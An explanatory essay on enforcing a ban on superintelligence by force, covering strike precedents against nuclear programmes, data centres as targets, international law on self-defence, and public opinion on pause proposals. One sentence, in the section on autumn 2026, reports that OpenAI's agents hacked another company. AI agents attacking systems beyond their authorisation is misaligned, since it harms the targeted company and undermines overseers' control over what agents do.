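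There are signs that Iran has become more interested in a bomb, though it denies wanting one. An Israeli strike at the start of the war killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies think his son and successor, Mojtaba, wants a warhead that a long-range missile could carry, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Much of their information about his views predates the war, so it is not evidence that the attacks changed his mind. But The Jerusalem Post reported that the agencies also believe his father's death intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions.

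Iran has also moved centrifuges into a fortified complex under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. In response, the Pentagon has hurried to test munitions that may reach deeper than those it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran were negotiating quietly by November 2026. Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

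A delay of six months would be a poor return for people who think a ban must last decades. If each attack on a determined state's AI project delayed it by that much, thirty years of delay would take about 60 attacks. If each had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would be

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

If each attack delayed the project by five years instead, six would be enough, and the risk would be about 6%. No state would endure 60 attacks without giving up or fighting back, so the calculation only illustrates how much the result depends on the length of each delay.

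### What a larger set of cases shows

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when attacks are hardest to justify under international law.

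The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), the same two scholars count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel: the disputed raid on Osirak and the 2007 attack on a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, which North Korea had apparently helped to build. The Syrian strike is the clearest success, since no public evidence shows that Syria tried to replace the reactor. But a civil war began there four years later, so nobody knows what the Syrian government would have done without the war.

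Fuhrmann and Kreps think these two raids partly succeeded because each target was in one place that Israel could find. Iraq also depended on a foreign supplier, France, which refused to help it again. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran was different because its facilities were spread out, it might have secret ones, and its experts could rebuild. The 2025 strikes did more physical damage than that warning might suggest, but the uranium that nobody can find is the kind of problem they described.

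A research summary from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly distinguishes attacking a single research reactor from attacking a state that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel. A country that had just started an AI project with imported chips would be more like Syria in 2007. The United States and China have many sites and many thousands of experts, so they would be even harder to stop than Iran.

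### Data centres as targets in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial data centre was hit in Bahrain, according to *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) from X-Risk Daily, a newsletter that software compiles from other publications. A war had begun the day before, and Iran was attacking targets linked to the United States in neighbouring countries, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

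The attack shows that a state at war may treat commercial data centres as targets and can reach them with fairly cheap weapons. This matters for AI because OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 that they would build one of the world's largest AI sites in Abu Dhabi. But the attack provides little evidence about whether a strike would stop an AI project, since Amazon's data centres rent computing power to businesses and governments for ordinary work, and Iran was not trying to interrupt the training of a particular model.

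### How a data centre differs from a reactor

An AI site with 100,000 chips is at least as easy to find as a reactor because of its size, power supply and heat, but its purpose is much harder to identify. A reactor has only a few possible uses, and inspectors can measure the plutonium it makes. The operator of a data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. An attacker could therefore misjudge the danger a data centre poses even after locating it exactly.

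AI computing is also concentrated for now, though Delaney notes that a state under attack might carry on in hardened sites or train a model across several locations. Google reported in 2023 that it had already trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across more than one data centre.

A data centre's buildings are quick to replace. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to build a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, whereas the Osirak reactor, which France agreed to supply in 1975, was still unfinished six years later. The chips are harder to replace, since they would cost about $3 billion and come from very few factories. A country that could still buy them might recover from a strike within months, but one under an effective embargo might need many years.

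Strikes would work best against a country that other governments had already cut off from chips, and badly against one that could order replacements. This makes the embargo at least as important as the bombing. Similarly, France's refusal to rebuild the Osirak reactor did more lasting damage to Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb than the loss of the reactor itself. The need for an embargo also weakens the view that strikes are a substitute for civil pressure.

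The other large difference is that software can survive the loss of the building. Developers save copies of a model regularly while they train it, so if one copy is elsewhere, an attack may destroy only hours or days of training. The numbers that make up a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up

$$10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{terabytes}$$

An AI model's weights can fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and copies can be kept in twenty places at once. Iran's missing uranium, by contrast, is a fixed amount of material that can't be copied. A rival may also have stolen a copy of the model, in which case an attack would leave the danger in place and change only who controlled it.

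Even so, a saved model can't run without chips, and continuing its training takes as many chips as before. An attack that destroyed most of a country's chips could delay its AI project for a long time even if every file survived. The files from an unfinished project may also be harmless, unlike a copy of a finished superintelligence.

### How better methods shrink the target

All of this assumes that a dangerous project needs a large data centre, which better methods may change. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take

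$$\frac{10{,}000}{3^{5}} \approx 41\ \text{chips}$$

in five years. Forty-one H100s draw about 29 kilowatts, roughly as much as 25 American homes, and would fit in a large cupboard. That is well below the 100 chips at which Scher and colleagues expect searches to become difficult. So within five years, a project that an air force could target might become one that nobody could find.

Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study Scher and colleagues cite, examined language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The range makes an enormous difference over five years:

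| Time for the computing needed to halve | Fall in one year | Chips needed after five years, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | About 510 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | About 55 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2 or 3 |

These figures may exaggerate what a small hidden project could do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the past improvement came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. A team with 41 chips would therefore gain less from new research than the calculation suggests. But AI systems now write most of the code at some leading companies, and if they also speed up the search for better methods, improvement may be faster than the past rate.

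How long a threat to bomb data centres could work also depends on how many of today's chips it would take to build superintelligence, which nobody knows. If it would take 10 million, and that number fell by a factor of three each year, a project would still need about 41,000 after five years, and the number would stay above 100 for more than ten. If 10,000 would already be enough, the threat could work for much less time.

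This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware. If its research ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the 10,000-chip project would still need about 4,000 chips after five years. Shrinking to about 42 chips would take thirty years instead of five. On these numbers, the research ban would do more than any single strike to keep projects large enough for other governments to find.

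Airstrikes can't do much to enforce the draft treaty's limits on AI research. A researcher looking for a more efficient training method may need only a few chips and an ordinary office, so the draft relies on interviews, auditors and whistleblowers. A country outside the treaty would not let the interviewers and auditors in. Its scientists could keep improving their methods, and the other governments would be less likely each year to find the project they had threatened to destroy.

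## Whether a strike on a non-member country would be lawful

A country that never joined a ban on superintelligence would not be breaking any commitment by building a large data centre. Under the prevailing reading of international law, other countries could not lawfully bomb the data centre without permission from the United Nations Security Council. Some respected lawyers read the rules more loosely, but a strike over AI would be hard to justify even under their tests.

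### The rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, or to threaten it. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*:

- The state on whose territory the force is used consents to it.
- The Security Council authorises force under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to international peace.
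- A state defends itself under Article 51 against an armed attack.

The right to self-defence in Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this would make a country wait until it was attacked. Most lawyers think it may act slightly earlier, citing a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate.

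Lawyers still disagree about how early a state may act:

| When a state may use force | Whether this covers a half-built data centre |
|---|---|
| Once an armed attack has begun | No |
| When an attack is about to begin | No |
| At the last chance to stop an attack that the enemy is able and committed to make | Probably not |
| Whenever a grave danger may arise later | Possibly, but few states or lawyers accept this rule |

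Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, supports the "last window of opportunity" test, which he explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). It allows a state to strike first only if an attack is almost certain and the enemy has the means to carry it out and has "irrevocably committed itself" to doing so. Schmitt calls force that fails this test preventive, and thinks only the Security Council can make it lawful.

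### Whether building AI is an armed attack

MIRI's draft treaty bases its Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, the right of self-defense against armed attack, but the danger MIRI describes is mainly an accident. A government that builds superintelligence because it expects to get rich has not committed itself to attacking anyone. Schmitt's test requires that commitment, so a strike on that government would fail the test however close the danger is.

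An advocate could answer that the superintelligence itself would be the attacker. Since the attacks of September 2001, several states have claimed a right of self-defence against armed groups as well as governments. But those groups already existed and had plans, whereas the coalition would be bombing a building to prevent a superintelligence from being created. The legal case is a little better under MAIM, which assumes that a rival may want superintelligence in order to dominate others. But a state that wants the power to attack has not committed itself to using it, and most armies already have that power.

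Article XII of the draft would also let a member act when someone "imminently intends" to carry out prohibited AI work, whereas the usual law of self-defence requires an imminent attack, not just research that might one day lead to one. A 10% chance of extinction would fall short of Schmitt's standard of near certainty, although someone who only counts expected deaths could favour a strike at that level of risk.

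Corn and Jensen, who considered AI research directly, concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence as a response. They were writing about ordinary strategic competition, not extinction, so they don't answer MIRI's argument. But they show how far the draft departs from the way lawyers usually think about a rival's technology.

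Corn and Jensen are more permissive about sabotage. They think that corrupting the data a rival uses to train its AI, known as data poisoning, would probably not count as force, so the saboteur would not need to claim self-defence. It might still break the rule against coercing another state over matters that are its own to decide, and they think this depends largely on the saboteur's aim. This makes sabotage under MAIM harder to defend legally, because MAIM's supporters want it to make a rival change its policy. Sabotage that breaks equipment is closer to force. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet worm was a use of force, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

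Even announcing an airstrike policy could be unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may not threaten force it could not lawfully use. On the court's view, if a strike would be unlawful, the advance warning Yudkowsky wants governments to give would also break the UN Charter.

### The verdicts on Osirak and Iran

Israel defended its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned it as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States. The Council told Israel not to carry out or threaten such attacks again, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology for peaceful purposes. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27*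 went further and called the raid an "act of aggression".

The ban on force protects countries whether or not they admit inspectors. Supporters of a strike could still argue that a country that kept inspectors out of its data centres would get less sympathy than Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, as the Council mentioned in its favour. Israel broke the ban when it struck Osirak, but the Council imposed no sanctions. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent for striking a country outside a treaty, but it is an example of a state doing something similar without being sanctioned, not of a lawful strike. The cases also differ because in 1981 the country outside the treaty was Israel, the attacker.

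The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 divided lawyers more. Israel said this was its last window of opportunity to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic thought the attack almost certainly illegal because, as Middle East Eye summarised his argument, Iran had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, agreed in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the strikes were closer to preventive war than self-defence, and noted that negotiations were still under way. Schmitt thought Israel's case was arguable, but that reasonable lawyers could reject it.

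Far fewer lawyers defended the war that began in February 2026. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany describe a broad consensus that the war went beyond self-defence, and say even Schmitt saw no justification like the one he had considered in 2025. Lewis and Zengerle report that the US State Department argued in a statement that the United States had been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, so it did not matter whether an attack was imminent. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, rejects this argument because the two countries were not actively fighting when the war began.

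Someone could apply the same argument to North Korea, Yudkowsky's main example of a holdout, because the Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. There has been little fighting in the seventy years since, so the argument would probably fail for the same reason.

To justify its strikes on Iran, Israel could cite decades of Iranian calls for its destruction, two missile attacks in 2024 and a large stock of enriched uranium. Most lawyers who wrote about the strikes were not persuaded by this evidence, and a coalition that bombed a commercial data centre would probably have nothing comparable.

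### Why a treaty cannot bind outsiders

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Countries that join an AI ban could give up some of their own rights, much as members of the African Union have agreed to let it intervene in their countries to stop genocide, but they could not give up the rights of a non-member. If their treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails.

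An unlawful strike would also have legal consequences that the members could not cancel among themselves. The country they bombed could defend itself under Article 51, and its allies could help it. D'Alessandra adds that when one state commits aggression, all others have a duty not to assist the aggression and to cooperate in ending it. These duties are hard to reconcile with Article XII, in which members promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression.

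Critics of Yudkowsky's plan point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody bombed their programmes. When India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests and urged both to join the treaty, but it did not authorise force. Ten years later the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India anyway. Other countries did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which were all members of the treaty.

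The comparison shows that governments have not treated staying outside an arms treaty as a reason for war. It is less useful for deciding what they should do if one non-member could kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls a policy of striking non-members extraordinary and argues that the danger requires it, without claiming that it is ordinary law.

A ban on superintelligence might eventually bind countries that never joined it if it became customary law, meaning a rule that nearly all states follow because they believe the law requires it. Weise (2012) argues that customary law already forbids even countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty from developing nuclear weapons. If that is right, a ban on superintelligence could develop in the same way, though custom usually takes years to form and a state that objects from the start can often stay exempt. Even if the ban did bind a holdout, a breach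 would justify measures such as suspending trade agreements but would not by itself justify bombing, because the prohibition on force also covers reprisals.

### Whether the scale of the harm changes the test

Schmitt thinks states have more leeway when a mistake could end their existence. He mentions principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, published in 2012, under which the likely scale of an attack helps determine whether it is imminent. He also cites the International Court of Justice, which declined in 1996 to rule out the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was at stake.

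This is the best legal material an extinction-risk advocate has, since no harm is larger than the death of everyone. But Bethlehem was writing about attacks by armed groups, and he lists scale alongside the probability and immediacy of the attack, not in place of them. The court was discussing which weapons a state might use in self-defence, not whether a state could treat research as an attack. Schmitt also thinks that when a threat is ambiguous, the side that made it should bear the risk of being misunderstood, but a country training an AI to run its hospitals has not made a threat.

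Lawyers also worry about who else would use a looser rule. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Are the US attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities lawful?* warns that without an imminence requirement, any state could go to war over a hypothetical attack. The leading AI projects are American, so a rule allowing strikes on dangerous ones would give China a legal argument for bombing data centres in Texas. Yudkowsky might accept that if the United States were the holdout, but an American government probably would not.

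Nineteenth-century lawyers placed a state's right of self-preservation above its ordinary legal duties. Cohen and Shany think this right may be returning because the Security Council has failed to deal with threats to some states' existence. An AI coalition could claim this right too, but Cohen and Shany consider its return highly problematic because any state could abuse it.

Governments sometimes tolerate force that lawyers consider illegal. Canada and Australia supported the 2026 attack on Iran within hours, and Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Gill thinks a few unlawful operations may have been excusable, such as NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo and perhaps Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor. He writes that in each case a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required. A strike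 on a single data centre after months of failed talks might meet those conditions. The coalition would then be asking other governments to excuse the attack, which they would be much more likely to do if they already feared superintelligence.

### The route through the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise force against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack. The Council decides what counts as such a threat, and in 2014 it included the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could probably include a superintelligence project. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, so it could extend a treaty banning AI to countries that had refused to sign it. It did something similar in 2004, when it ordered all states to ban terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

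Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for Protective Actions, but Chapter VII gives the power to act to the Security Council, whereas their draft agreement gives it to each member. They also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran, neither of which the Council expressly authorised. These cases show that powerful states use force without the Council's permission, but they don't establish that doing so is lawful.

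The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to authorise force, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision. It could therefore never authorise a strike on Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, or on the United States or China. A strike on North Korea is harder to rule out. If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would block the vote, but Russia might. It signed a defence treaty with North Korea in 2024 and in the same year vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on the country.

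Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, thought states should take any good case for preventive war to the Security Council. If it refused, he said in a passage quoted in iranians.global's *Expert Opinions*, there would "by definition" be time to try other strategies, such as negotiation and containment. His argument is reasonable when others can watch the danger, as they can with an army or a missile programme. But a coalition that obeyed the Council could wait too long if MIRI is right that nobody can see AI's point of no return coming. If MIRI is wrong, ignoring the Council would mean starting an illegal war when diplomats still had time to deal with the danger.

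Even with the Security Council's permission, an attacker would still have to obey the rules on targets. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies these rules to Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. An attacker must do everything feasible to check that a site contributes to military action, and must treat it as civilian if the evidence is insufficient. A data centre used to train a superintelligence for drug discovery might contribute nothing to any army, so it might not be a lawful target even if the training were extremely dangerous.

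## How talk of force affects proposals for a pause

Yudkowsky thinks people who want a ban on superintelligence should say openly that enforcing it might take airstrikes. Other advocates worry that talk of airstrikes will make people stop listening to anyone who wants to slow AI down. Nobody appears to have tested either view directly. The two sides mostly offer opinion, and the evidence comes from how politicians and opponents have reacted, surveys on related questions, and experiments on other subjects.

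### From *TIME* to the White House

A reporter raised Yudkowsky's article at the White House the day after *TIME* published it. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. He then told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy.

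The transcript records laughter at the prediction of extinction. Jean-Pierre said several times that the government had a "comprehensive process" for AI, mentioned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights it had published the previous October, and thanked Doocy for the drama. Neither mentioned airstrikes, so the airstrike line can't be the only reason the movement looks eccentric.

Opponents of regulation soon put more emphasis on force. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen accused AI doomers of calling for violence while arguing against restrictions on AI in general, most of which have nothing to do with bombing. A law that requires safety tests doesn't call for military force, but an opponent can say that its supporters will ask for much more later.

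Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers a version of this worry. It grants that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, but it expects the next requests to be external safety audits and chips that report their location. It guesses that these would add perhaps 1% to the burden on American companies. It quotes PauseAI as an example of the most extreme campaigners, and PauseAI asks for an international pause "enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign.

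PauseAI's proposed treaty addresses the fear that America would stop alone, but it does not explain what would happen if a country signed and then cheated. Because a treaty cannot enforce itself, an opponent can say that enforcement would mean the airstrikes Yudkowsky has written about, whether or not PauseAI wants them.

### Candour against silence

Yudkowsky defends speaking openly about force partly because he thinks a ban without enforcement is not credible and critics would have treated silence about enforcement as an oversight. He was still misquoted, but people who were proposing a national ban on new data centres still asked for his opinion later.

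MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested language and might turn against AI if someone made the case clearly. Scott Alexander remarks in *Book Review* that MIRI and its more cautious rivals would each say what they believe anyway, and that each "coincidentally" thinks its own message works better. That is a good reason to discount both sides' claims about persuasion.

Alexander also suggests why a drastic remedy might make the danger harder to believe. People often hear claims that would change everything if true, such as that sperm counts are collapsing or that the bees are dying. Acting on all of them would be very inconvenient, so people tend to assume they are false. Alexander admits that he does this too, and thinks the habit has some value. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But the same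 habit left America unprepared for COVID. On this account, people are likely to dismiss the risk of AI extinction more quickly if acting on it means risking nuclear war.

A 2014 experiment on climate change supports this. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people a scientific forecast of warming and a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was government regulation, and 55% did when it was free-market technology. The experiment concerned taxes and regulation rather than military force, and the effect depended on politics. Still, most people of any party probably dislike the idea of risking nuclear war more than Republicans dislike a carbon tax.

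Experiments on protest by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg give little reason to think that Yudkowsky helps PauseAI by making it look reasonable in comparison, as defenders of candour might hope. Extreme tactics, such as destroying property, raised support for the moderate faction in those experiments, but an extreme agenda did not. Yudkowsky combines an extreme demand with lawful tactics.

The best precedent for leaving enforcement unspecified is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined. It has no clause on punishing a member that breaks it, and governments have argued over each case as it came up. Leaving enforcement unspecified also makes it easier for people who would disagree about force to campaign together, as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice did when they signed the October 2025 statement. The drawback is that voters may support a ban without knowing what it could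 commit them to, and some may feel deceived when they find out.

Yudkowsky's strategic argument does not require campaigners to talk about airstrikes in public. In his Russian example, the Russian government has to know that the allies will strike, and diplomats could tell it that. It would learn almost nothing about what the allies will do from a magazine article by a private citizen. Yudkowsky's moral argument, that people who ask for a law should admit what it may take to enforce it, does apply to campaigners. An advocate can accept that argument and still discuss force only when asked.

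### What surveys show

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that eight in ten think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half gave high importance to competing with China. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

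Support for a ban depends heavily on the wording:

- Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI before there was proof that people could control it safely, or wanted nobody to build it at all. This combines people who would accept it on a condition with people who never would.
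- In an earlier poll, reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.
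- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies. They preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%.

Public support for a ban can be about two thirds or about a fifth, depending on the alternative offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its questions merit close reading, but polls from organisations without that aim also show a great deal of unease.

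None of these results measures support for force. There seems to be no published survey on whether people would still want a ban if enforcing it might mean bombing a data centre in another country. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describes a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AI timelines, thresholds and loss of control. Their views on strikes would be especially useful because some of them might have to advise on one.

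Opinion about the June 2025 strikes on Iran is the nearest substitute. In a CNN poll taken just afterwards, 56% of Americans disapproved and 44% approved. About eight in ten Republicans approved, while nearly nine in ten Democrats disapproved. People in both parties worry about AI, but an airstrike ordered by one party's president might quickly divide them.

A survey experiment could settle part of the question cheaply. Researchers would describe the same treaty to two groups and mention airstrikes to only one. Suppose 60% of the first group supports the treaty and mentioning force lowers support to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each group would need about

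$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^{2}} \approx 1{,}500\ \text{people}$$

That is larger than most of these polls, but a national campaign could easily afford it. It would measure only a first reaction, not how people respond after opponents have repeated the word "bombing" for three years.

### The autumn of 2026

The debate revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon asked other researchers to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, but he did not call for force.

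Coxon's critics complained that he had asked for too little. Forlini objected that Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project to shut down, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz said that such generalities would lead to "terrible policy". Coxon's lack of a remedy drew ridicule, as Yudkowsky's explicit one had. Coxon's warning spread much further than most earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that leaving out force helped, because he was an insider who had given up his shares and OpenAI's agents had recently hacked another company.

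A few days later, Dario Amodei made an even milder proposal, calling for a slower pace. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and none of his three steps involves military action.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, had been attacking Anthropic's position for at least a year. In October 2025 he accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). In July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several tests, Sacks cited the results to argue for light regulation (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). The next month he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences.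 Amodei replied that whether regulation protects big companies or restrains them depends on what it contains (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks's answer to the September proposals was that the companies should go ahead and slow down. They could most easily avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, he wrote in a post quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He objected to what they wanted from the government:

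- They wanted relief from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel".
- They wanted an approval process, which he said would replace product liability, the rule that companies pay for harm their products cause.

He also questioned whether METR, the group that evaluates Anthropic's models, was independent.

Sacks could have made all of these objections even if Yudkowsky had never written about airstrikes in *TIME*. The objections are also hard to reconcile with each other. If China is about to overtake the United States, a voluntary halt by two American companies would do little to prevent superintelligence. Someone would have to deal with the Chinese companies, and that problem led Yudkowsky to write about force.

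Other opponents had different concerns. Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Nvidia's chief executive told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but does not trust Amodei to design it, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that by December Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

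Leaving force out of proposals for a pause did not win over people who oppose regulation for commercial or strategic reasons. It may have persuaded undecided officials and voters, but they rarely publish their reasons.

### Chip controls as non-proliferation

While advocates argued about treaties, the United States was already trying to keep advanced AI hardware from China. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces these controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the computing power it needs.

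The export controls have had gaps from the start. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and smugglers moved restricted ones through other countries. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2025) asked the government to close such loopholes. At the same hearing, a committee member promoted the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The government has also wavered, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

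Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times that month. If that is right, the rule could, without killing anyone, delay each Moonshot model by about as long as the 2025 bombing delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

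But these chip controls are an unusual kind of non-proliferation, because they offer China nothing in return and place no limit on American AI. Under the nuclear treaty, countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament. Anthropic defends the chip controls as a way to keep democratic countries ahead. MIRI wants to control chips to stop the race, but the American government has mainly used the controls to try to win it. Chinese officials therefore have an obvious reason to suspect that a pause proposed by Americans is another way to keep China behind.

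Chinese officials have voiced that suspicion. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Some Chinese scientists hold views closer to the advocates'. In 2024 Andrew Yao, the country's best-known computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a statement issued in Beijing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That would be a strict limit today, but it would not pause AI development generally.

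Chinese officials have said little in public about sabotaging data centres. The best guide to their views is probably their reaction to the June 2025 attacks on Iran, when the foreign ministry condemned the American strikes on nuclear sites as a serious violation of the UN Charter. China would therefore find it awkward to sign a treaty that provides for similar strikes on AI projects, though it might be more willing to discuss the subject in private. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Its purpose is modest, but officials who already talk to each other about accidents could also explain which projects would frighten them, without announcing a threat that neither side could easily withdraw.
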